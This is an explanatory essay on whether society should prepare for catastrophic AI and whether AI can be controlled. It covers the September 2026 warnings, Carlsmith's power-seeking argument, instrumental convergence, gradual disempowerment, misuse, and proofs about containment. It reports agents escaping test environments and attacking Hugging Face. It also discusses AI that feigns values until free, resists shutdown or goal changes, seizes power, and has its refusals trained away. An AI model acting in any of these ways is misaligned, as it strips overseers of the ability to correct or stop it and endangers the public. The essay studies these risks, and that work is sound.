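# Whether society should prepare for catastrophic AI, and whether AI can be controlled

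## The claims in dispute and how they reached the public

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that normally requires human intelligence, such as writing, programming or reading a medical scan. Some of the researchers who build it think that more powerful versions could kill everyone or permanently take away humanity's control over its future. Other researchers think the danger is remote, and the President of the United States has called it a hoax. The dispute is partly about facts that nobody can yet observe, and partly about what governments, companies and ordinary people should do in the meantime.

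AI systems in late 2026 are already very capable. Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years, AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, including Anthropic, which he runs. Companies also use these models as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) counts a mathematical result from Anthropic's rival OpenAI among the year's breakthroughs. The result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

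### Five separate claims

People who argue about the danger often run together five claims:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. People can control it.
3. People must control it.
4. People should not leave global problems, such as climate change and disease, to it.
5. Society should prepare people for the danger.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe is a forecast, and there is more than one way it could come true. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) distinguishes between people using powerful AI as a weapon and people losing control of the AI itself. Whether people can control AI is a technical question, and being certain of the danger does not settle it. Whether people must control AI is a judgement about duty. Someone who believes that people must control a very powerful AI but cannot would naturally conclude that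 nobody should build it.

Whether to leave global problems to AI is a separate question from whether AI can be controlled, because a system that stays under control can still recommend the wrong drug or a climate policy nobody voted for. Preparation can make sense even if a danger is unlikely, and schools hold fire drills although most of them never burn down. But preparation that only frightens people can do harm even when the danger is real.

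Amodei accepts some of the five claims and not others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), discussed below, he lists losing control of AI systems among the serious risks, and he wants companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up. He thinks AI can be controlled if companies build it in the right way. In remarks that CBS News reported in *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), he called the chance of something bad happening very low if they do and very high if they build it in the wrong way. But he does not want to stop AI from being used against disease, and he believes it could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. A reader could agree with him about the danger and still think it unwise to give AI so large a role in medicine. Yossi Mekelberg, a professor of international relations, leans that way. He welcomes AI in diagnosis and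 does not ask for research to stop, but he is frightened that AI could bypass human judgement altogether.

### What the terms mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. An engineered disease that could kill everyone is an example. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of a major disaster or worse, from which humanity could still recover, such as a cyberattack that cuts off electricity across a continent for a month. The press often uses one number for both. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) describes the debate over "p(doom)", the probability that a person assigns to an AI disaster. Such a figure means little unless the person specifies which disaster they mean and by when.

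Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A single system might, for example, outperform the best physicists at physics and the best diplomats at negotiation. One possible route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it is handing a growing share of its development work to AI, but that it has not reached recursive self-improvement and does not regard it as inevitable.

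Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very hard or impossible. For example, copies of a system could be running on hijacked computers in a hundred countries, with no government able to find them all. A control incident is a smaller event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed action that breaks the limits its operator set. The best-known example happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code.

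Control and alignment are also easy to confuse. Control is people's ability to understand, correct, limit, override and shut down an AI system, whatever its aims. An engineer who can cut off a trading program in the middle of a bad trade has control of it. An AI system is aligned when its aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend. For example, an aligned coding agent that has to make a program pass a test repairs the program rather than changing the test. A badly aligned system may do little harm while people can still stop it, but if nobody can stop a system that seems well aligned, avoiding harm depends on its alignment being as good as it looks.

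Samuel Marks, who works on safety research at Anthropic, wrote in a personal post in September 2026 that developers cannot program an AI to behave as they would like, the way they program ordinary software. He wrote that their current methods can nudge an AI towards better behaviour but cannot align it robustly. The plan, so far as he sees one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's systems.

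That plan is itself a case of delegation, which means handing a task or decision to AI. Delegation comes in three degrees. In medicine, for example, AI is a tool when a doctor has it measure a tumour on a scan and does the rest alone. It is an adviser when it recommends a treatment and the doctor accepts or refuses. It is the decision-maker when it prescribes a drug and no doctor reviews the case before the patient takes it. Someone who objects to "leaving health to AI" may object only to the third.

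Preparation also has more than one meaning. Societal adaptation means reducing the harm done by a given AI capability at a given level of spread, without restricting the AI itself. For example, a hospital might keep paper procedures in case a cyberattack takes down its computers. Psychological preparation means helping people understand a threat, bear the knowledge of it, and act usefully before or during it, for instance by teaching a family how to check whether a frightening phone call is genuine. It depends heavily on what psychologists call efficacy, a person's belief that a protective action works and that they can take it.

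Two therapists whom CBS News interviewed after the September 2026 warnings advised anxious clients to limit how much they read about AI and focus on what they can control. This advice may well relieve distress, but it doesn't prepare people to act in an emergency.

### The warnings before 2026

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known scholarly case for this fear in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could gain decisive power over them while pursuing goals that took no account of them, so its makers would have to work out how to control it before they built it. For some years, mainly specialists discussed the argument.

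In 2023 the dispute moved into the AI industry. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI, left Google that year to speak more freely about the dangers. In March an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Unlike the letter, the statement called for no particular measure, so signatories could go on building AI at full speed, as several did.

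Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, took a much harder line in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think building superintelligence with anything like present methods would almost certainly cause human extinction, and they want a worldwide ban. Part of their argument is that developers grow an AI system through training rather than craft its behaviour piece by piece. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compared the result to human appetite. Early humans ate more or less what was good for them, and an observer would have seen at most a hint of trouble in their fondness for honeycomb. The gap between what they liked and what they needed became obvious only when humans were clever enough to make new foods. If the comparison holds, good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence that much more capable ones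 will behave well.

### September 2026

By the time the subject reached a mass audience, the argument was more than a decade old. Fortune (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior people had given much the same warning. But circumstances had changed. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had also signed an open letter, "Pacing The Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (*Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*).

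On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a model. In a thread on X, which the Hindustan Times quoted at length in *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit in private that they are afraid. He said that many at OpenAI carry on because they have not taken in what is at stake, while those at Anthropic understand the stakes but trust nobody else to get there first. He expected that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might take something as drastic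 as a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

Leaving cost him money, which is one reason to believe he is sincere. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He could still be wrong, and outsiders cannot check his account of what executives say in private.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods, backed him in public. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10%, which he presented as a personal judgement, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. In a second post he said that the risk from present models was low and that his worry was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. When the BBC's *Newsnight*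 asked Hinton about the figure, he called it "not unreasonable".

Coxon's "end of the decade" is about four years away, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. The Irish site TechCentral.ie noted that many reports repeated, in some form, the claim that AI could kill off humanity "within the decade", which could refer to either date. Hubinger's remark about present models received less coverage. Anthropic replied that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and called for a lawful and verifiable way for companies to coordinate the pace of their releases.

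Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, as Kaitlyn Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Lambert says they spread so fast because the Hugging Face incident and the year's scientific results had made the public more receptive than it was to earlier warnings, and because fear is the simplest story to pass on. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball blames the industry, which he thinks has taught the public for years to respond this way.

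In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday, September 12, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first, he writes, is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now does more of the work of building the next generation, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the Hugging Face incident. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Humanity could recover from such a catastrophe. The forecast is unusually testable because the period he names ends in September 2027.

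In 2023 he thought a slowdown was pointless because models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He now argues that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take the time to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm it.

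His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic commits itself to this at once, with desks, badges and company laptops. According to the Hungarian site Qubit, in *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), the evaluators may publish what they find without Anthropic's editorial control, though the company may black out passages that are sensitive for security, legal or commercial reasons.
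- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the United States this might require the government to waive antitrust law, as the Associated Press explained in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).
- Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, China above all. The New Indian Express, in *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, lists four levels of ambition here, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause, which Amodei himself thinks unlikely.

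The evaluators' access is the only measure that binds Anthropic now, and the rest depends on action by rivals and governments. Amodei also wants the democracies to keep as large a lead over China as they can, partly by refusing to sell it advanced chips, because he thinks they can slow down only as far as that lead allows. The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension in asking a country both to slow down and to pull further ahead. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed the essay within 48 hours. By Monday, share prices had fallen and the UN's human rights chief was calling for urgent action.

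That same Monday, September 14, President Donald Trump answered in six posts on his network, Truth Social. He called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax, and compared it to the investigation of his links with Russia and to global warming, as RTL Today reported in *I am the hoax buster* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the country could not afford to lose the race with China. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, which The New Republic quoted in *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. Economists have long answered that established firms often welcome rules that hold back their competitors. But the question is about the motives of the people giving the warning, which can still be true if they are self-interested.

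The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson gave reporters a narrower reading, quoted in Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. He said the hoax was the claim that everyone will be dead in ten years. Hubinger had not made that claim. If the chance is somewhat more than one in ten, survival is much more likely, and a person can expect to survive and still think the risk is unacceptable.

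## How an uncontrolled AI could cause a catastrophe

People who warn of an AI catastrophe may mean any of three scenarios. An AI system could seize power against its makers' wishes. People could hand over so much work and so many decisions to AI that they lose their influence without anyone seizing it. Or someone could use an obedient AI as a weapon. A defence against one scenario may not protect against the others.

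### The argument for a sudden loss of control

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith sets out, step by step, the argument that AI could seize power. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on such risks. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would affect those plans.

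His argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. He gives each a probability on the assumption that the ones before it are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to use (40%).
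4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The damage in premise 4 is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. Carlsmith does not assume that the events in premise 5 would follow overnight, or that one system would come to dominate the world.

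### Whether the systems would have goals, and which ones

The rise of AI agents since 2021 has strengthened the first two premises. Carlsmith's main doubt about premise 2 was that specialised tools might together do the same work without any system that plans for itself. Katja Grace, a researcher at the AI Impacts project, developed that doubt further in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which lists the gaps she saw in the usual argument for existential risk.

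One gap is what it means for a machine to have a goal. An agent that always did whatever best served a fixed goal would have a reason to control anything that could affect that goal. But no physical machine can do all the computation this requires, and a useful one may do far less. Grace imagines a robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to do so, and nothing in it would make it pursue a goal more consistently. She thinks customers may prefer such machines, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw.

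Grace also described a future in which most demand was for systems that turn an input into an output, such as a question into an answer, but the spread of agents has made that future less likely. Her distinction still matters, because an agent can plan a week of programming without trying to arrange the rest of the world to suit the program. But Carlsmith's argument requires only a system that makes plans and can see when power would help them succeed, not a perfect maximiser.

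Premise 3 depends on how hard it is to give such a system the right goals. Developers often train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want. In an experiment that Carlsmith cites, a program in a boat-racing game earned rewards for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even with a perfect measure, a system could learn the wrong goal. Suppose developers train a system to get out of mazes, and a green arrow happens to mark every exit. The system may learn to look for green arrows, and its developers will not find out until it enters a maze where the arrow is somewhere else.

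Grace accepts that AI systems will probably have somewhat different values from ours, but she doubts that small differences would be catastrophic. People's values also differ, and most of us would not expect a catastrophe if someone else's values shaped the future. She compares learning values to learning faces. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but an image generator trained on many photographs almost never does. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out one, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace thinks a person writing down values from memory might make that mistake, but a system that learns from a great deal of data is unlikely to.

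She acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. A capable system that understood its situation could pretend to have the values its trainers wanted until it was free to act on its own. In that case its real values could be almost anything, and more training data might only teach it to pretend better.

David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more optimistic about today's language models. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person a tumour to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can interpret a crude instruction as a person would mean it. But Carlsmith had already distinguished understanding what people want from being motivated to do it, and a chat answer is much better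 evidence of understanding than of motivation.

Goals can also be short-term or long-term. Grace points out that a player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game has no reason to spend the time gathering resources for later games. Companies rarely need hundred-year plans, so they may have little reason to train AI to make such plans. Carlsmith agrees that short-term goals would probably make AI safer, although an extremely capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time.

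### How a harmless goal could lead to a grab for power

An AI system could seek power as a means to another goal even if its developers never trained it to want power. Bostrom calls this idea instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals tend to find the same things useful for achieving them, including resources, better technology and their own survival.

OpenAI produced a simple example when it trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, not for touching the blocks and ramps that lay around. But the hiders learned to wall themselves in with the blocks. When the seekers learned to use a ramp to get in, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their own room. The hiders had no use for the ramp themselves, but controlling it kept the seekers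 from using it. The same reasoning applies to an off switch, because a system cannot finish any task once people have switched it off.

In 2021 the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form, which Thorstad explains in detail. They define the power that an agent has in a situation *s* as

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with earlier ones. E is the average over all the goals the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is. So an agent has power if it can expect to do well from where it is, whatever its goal is.

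A small example shows why this favours staying switched on. Suppose a machine can either shut down, which leaves it in one final state, or stay on and settle in whichever of two other states it prefers. There are six ways to rank the three states from best to worst. Shutdown comes top in two of them, and in the other four the machine does better by staying on. If staying on gave it 99 states to choose from, shutdown would come top in one ranking in a hundred. Roughly, the general theorem is that if staying on offers a match for every option that shutting down offers, at least as many ways of distributing the rewards favour staying on as favour shutting down.

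Thorstad accepts the theorem but doubts that we can learn much about real machines from it, because it counts possible goals and training does not pick a goal at random. He gives the example of an old lady whom he could help across the street, rob, blackmail or murder. He would rather help her, and adding more crimes to the list does not make him any likelier to have turned out a criminal. He also imagines replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that a machine can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. But a sensible machine would presumably see that one way of counting sheep is much like another. The number of states is then a poor guide to whether the machine would enter Dreamland, and likewise to whether it would avoid shutdown.

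Thorstad's broader objection is that something can be useful without being worth pursuing by any means. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. For the argument to work, AI systems must want power so much that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that self-preservation may be useful for many goals, but that concluding machines would resist shutdown to a catastrophic degree requires substantial further assumptions.

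These objections work well against the claim that almost any intelligent machine would try to take over, but they are weaker against Carlsmith's version, which is about systems that already have bad goals. Thorstad's scruples keep him from robbing the bank, but under premise 3, developers find it hard to give AI reliable scruples. Carlsmith also points out that people's interest in power depends on how easily they can get it. Few people devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, because they would probably fail, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. He accepts that training might produce systems that never consider seizing power even when it would help them, but he suspects this would be hard to achieve in a system that is otherwise good at planning.

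### Whether people could stop it

An AI that seeks power may still fail to get it, or getting it may take more effort than it is worth. Grace says that taking over the universe would, strictly speaking, help her find romance, but would take an absurd amount of effort. Taking over would presumably be easier for a superhuman AI, but whether it would be the AI's best plan depends on how much easier.

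She also doubts that intelligence brings as much power as the argument assumes. A Stone Age genius might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean because he benefits from what millions of other people have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of someone as brilliant as John von Neumann. So there is little reason to expect a machine somewhat cleverer than one person to outdo a whole society. Its owners would probably keep the money it earned, and it might have no legal right to own anything.

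This is a good argument against the idea that one clever machine could conquer the world in a week, but it is weaker when there are millions of machines. Grace thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at working together. She also thinks AI systems with the combined ability of a million present-day civilisations could probably take over. Carlsmith adds that copies of a system might coordinate much better than groups of people, and that they could get people to help by paying, persuading or threatening them.

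People would also have chances to correct their mistakes. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first, such as AI systems stealing money or taking control of infrastructure, and he thinks these could lead to product recalls, new laws and even bans. This is a large part of why he gives premise 5 a probability of only 40%. The Hugging Face incident looks like an early warning of this kind. But corrections may come too late if AI improves very quickly, and careful developers may lose ground to careless ones. A system with long-term goals might also behave well for years, until it had a good chance of winning.

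Premise 6 also has critics. Some philosophers think the machines that replaced us might be wiser than we are, or that a future without people would not be a loss. Carlsmith replies that humanity may one day decide to share power with AI, but it should make that choice deliberately, and losing power by accident would take the choice away.

### What the probabilities come to

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. The result depends heavily on premises 3 and 5, which concern how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people can contain unsafe ones. Only these two premises change in the table.

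| Premise 3 | Premise 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 40% (Carlsmith) | 40% (Carlsmith) | 5% |
| 80% | 80% | 21% |

Two people could therefore agree on four of the six premises and still get answers that differ by a factor of 64. Premise 1 matters less. A reader in 2026 might treat it as certain, given how capable AI has become, but that alone raises the result only to about 8%.

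Carlsmith does not put much weight on his exact figure. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

Some critics think that an argument with this many steps makes catastrophe look too unlikely. If a cautious forecaster gives each of six steps a 50% chance, the total is less than 2%, whatever the subject. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* records his view that forecasters who refuse to give any step a high probability can make almost anything look impossible.

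The problem is how people estimate the later steps. *The multiple stage fallacy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who estimated Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination one stage at a time. To judge the later contests, Silver needed to imagine that Trump had already won the earlier ones and change his opinion of him accordingly, but he probably kept his original opinion.

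The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose you think controlling AI is equally likely to be easy or very hard. Premises 3 and 5 each have a 10% chance of being true if it is easy, and a 90% chance if it is hard. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall. The chance that both are true is 41%, not the 25% you would get by multiplying, because the premises tend to be true together. If premise 3 is true, control is probably hard, so premise 5 is much more likely to be true too.

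Carlsmith knew about this problem. He also tried a version with only three premises, which again gave about 5%, but this was a weak check because he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent. Using fewer premises can also hide how many things have to go wrong. His figure may also be too low, because AI could seize power even if one of his premises were false, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

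The disagreement over these premises is mostly about how the world works, and much less about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI, and compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk in 9,182 pairs. About 40% of the basic disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. The guests do not represent experts in general, and the models had to infer many premises that the speakers left unstated. In one comparison, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure. Both questions bear directly on premise 5 of Carlsmith's argument.

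### Gradual disempowerment

Grace's final objection is that the argument would also prove that corporations will destroy the world. They pursue goals that do not match humanity's, they seek power, and they can do things that no individual can. Yet people have mostly kept the harm corporations do within bounds. Grace notes that this may be because corporations consist of people, who can restrain them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) considers what would happen if institutions no longer needed people.

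They think that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income pays for labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs enough people alive to spread it. Voting and boycotts help too, but this dependence may matter more, and it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

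Companies and governments could stop depending on people through a series of reasonable decisions to use AI. Suppose a firm lets AI choose its suppliers because AI chooses faster and better. A competitor that has a person check every order loses business, and soon lets AI choose too. As AI takes over more jobs, the government collects less tax from workers and more from companies that run AI. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can often be less responsive to their citizens. If the government also automates its police and army, it no longer has to worry that officers and soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

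In the milder version of this future, people are rich but have little say in what happens. They still vote, but politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many people can no longer afford what they need to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to meet their basic needs. It classifies the risk as unintentional.

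Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems is not enough, because a catastrophe could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Being able to switch the systems off may not help much either, if any company or country that did so would fall behind its rivals. The government could tax AI and share out the money, but people who live on government payments have less influence over the government than people whose taxes pay for it.

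Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios portray the public as far too passive. The scenarios include many processes that make the problem worse and hardly any that counteract it. People have often resisted technology that threatened their livelihoods. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere, because the United States, China and the European Union have very different laws and institutions. He thinks fear of advanced AI could change how it develops before it arrives.

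His historical examples offer limited reassurance. He acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. More importantly, strikes work because employers need workers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI will gradually remove that need, so the successes of earlier protesters may not be a good guide. Differences between countries may not help much either, if countries that keep people in charge lose out to those that do not.

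Timing supports Jedlička's argument, because people can organise while they still have jobs and votes that matter. The public reaction in September 2026 suggests that many are paying attention. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the world will slide smoothly into disempowerment. But he does not show that resistance would succeed, and he accepts that some paths could still lead to the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear.

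### Deliberate misuse

An AI system could also help cause a catastrophe by doing exactly what its user wants. The usual examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons, where AI could supply skills and labour that an attacker lacks. A few people might attack many computer networks at once, which would otherwise take a large team of experts. Someone with little scientific training might get expert help in developing a dangerous disease.

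Controlling an AI does not prevent misuse, because the person in control may be the attacker. Alignment does not necessarily prevent it either. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, who wants only to make as many paper clips as possible and builds an AI, Fred, with the same goal. Fred is perfectly aligned with Bob but may still be dangerous to anyone who gets in their way. Carlsmith's 5% estimate excludes cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people, so any risk from misuse is additional.

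Stopping a dangerous user requires limits that the user cannot remove. The developer can train its AI to refuse certain requests, and can also watch for suspicious activity and close the accounts of people who abuse the system. These measures can work while the AI runs on the developer's computers. But if someone steals a copy, or the developer publishes one for anyone to download, an attacker can run it privately and try to train it to stop refusing.

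Defenders will have AI as well, and LeCun thinks this will keep the danger manageable. In one of the arguments that Koçak and colleagues analysed, he predicts that personal AI assistants will block manipulation attempts by hostile AI, much as spam filters block unwanted email. He also points out that people have always developed countermeasures to new technology. His argument is more convincing for cyberattacks than for biological attacks. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but developing a vaccine and giving it to enough people takes much longer, and the disease keeps spreading in the meantime. Yampolskiy's answer, that people can learn from a failure only if they survive it, is also most convincing for an engineered disease.

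Misuse could also lead to the loss of control that Carlsmith describes. Someone might order an AI agent to gather as much money and computing power as it can and to keep anyone from stopping it. If it succeeded, even the person who gave the order might be unable to stop it.

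## Whether people can control a system more capable than themselves

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that people would stop an AI power grab before it disempowered nearly everyone. That depends on how much control people can keep over a system more capable than themselves. Some researchers think people could not control a superintelligence at all, and a few have tried to prove this mathematically. The best-known proof is correct, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests.

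### What control would have to include

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, breaks control into five abilities in *Control Inversion* (2025). Suppose an AI system runs a city's electricity grid. To control it, engineers would have to be able to:

- understand what it is doing and why (comprehensibility)
- change what it aims for, for example from the cheapest supply to the most reliable (goal modification)
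- rule out certain actions, such as cutting off a hospital (behavioural boundaries)
- cancel a single decision while the system keeps running (decision override)
- turn the whole system off (emergency shutdown)

These abilities support one another. Engineers who do not understand the system will not know when to override it, and they will hesitate to shut it down if that would black out the city.

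Aguirre argues that nobody could keep these abilities over a superintelligence. People trying to control it would be competing with a system that is faster and better at strategy, and he expects them to lose whatever limits they set at the start. He thinks people could not follow the system's reasoning or keep up with it even if it were perfectly aligned. The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe makes control even harder.

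He compares people to a chief executive whose fast-growing company runs 50 times as fast as she does. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks. In *Import AI 435* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who finds the analogy "quite persuasive", explains that the staff mean well but cannot wait for her, so they work around her and gradually take over her decisions.

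The analogy is most convincing for understanding the system and overriding its decisions. The executive has time to read only summaries, which the company writes. By the time she cancels a decision, the staff have made many others that depend on it. Changing the system's goals raises a different problem. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains that the system may resist because the change would make it less likely to achieve its present goal.

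Speed matters less for boundaries and shutdown, because people can prepare both in advance. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, count measures taken beforehand as control, as well as real-time ones. A fuse cuts the current faster than any electrician could, and stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. Unlike a power surge, however, an AI might try to get around its safeguards, which would make it much harder to contain. The argument therefore depends more on the system's aims and strategic skill than on its speed.

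People also keep some control over experts who know far more than they do. A patient who understands nothing about surgery can still refuse an operation or ask for a second opinion. This works partly because other surgeons can judge the advice and no surgeon is powerful enough to ignore the law. People supervising a superintelligence would need some other way to check its advice.

Aguirre allows that developers might build a controllable superintelligence out of formally verified systems if they took extreme care and expanded its abilities gradually. Such systems have a mathematical proof of how they behave. He thinks this approach would require developers to reverse almost all of their current priorities.

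### The halting-problem proof

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) go further and argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that the theory of computation makes it impossible to contain a superintelligence.

Their proof relies on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936 about what is now called the halting problem, the problem of predicting whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. For example, a program that searches for a number with a certain property stops when it finds one, but runs forever if no such number exists. Turing proved that no program can make this prediction correctly for every program and every input. If such a predictor existed, you could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted. It would run forever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stop if the prediction was that it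 would run forever. The predictor would be wrong either way, so a perfect one cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harm would have to solve the same problem:

1. Suppose there is a checker that always finishes and correctly decides whether any given program, with any given input, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on that input and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
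3. Running T hurts nobody, because it has no effect outside the computer. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T stops, and does none if T runs forever.
4. Ask the checker whether HaltHarm is harmful. The answer also reveals whether T stops.
5. This would work for every T and every input, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do that, so no such checker exists.

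For example, if T searches for a number that does not exist, HaltHarm is safe, but the checker would have to determine that the number does not exist before it could confirm this.

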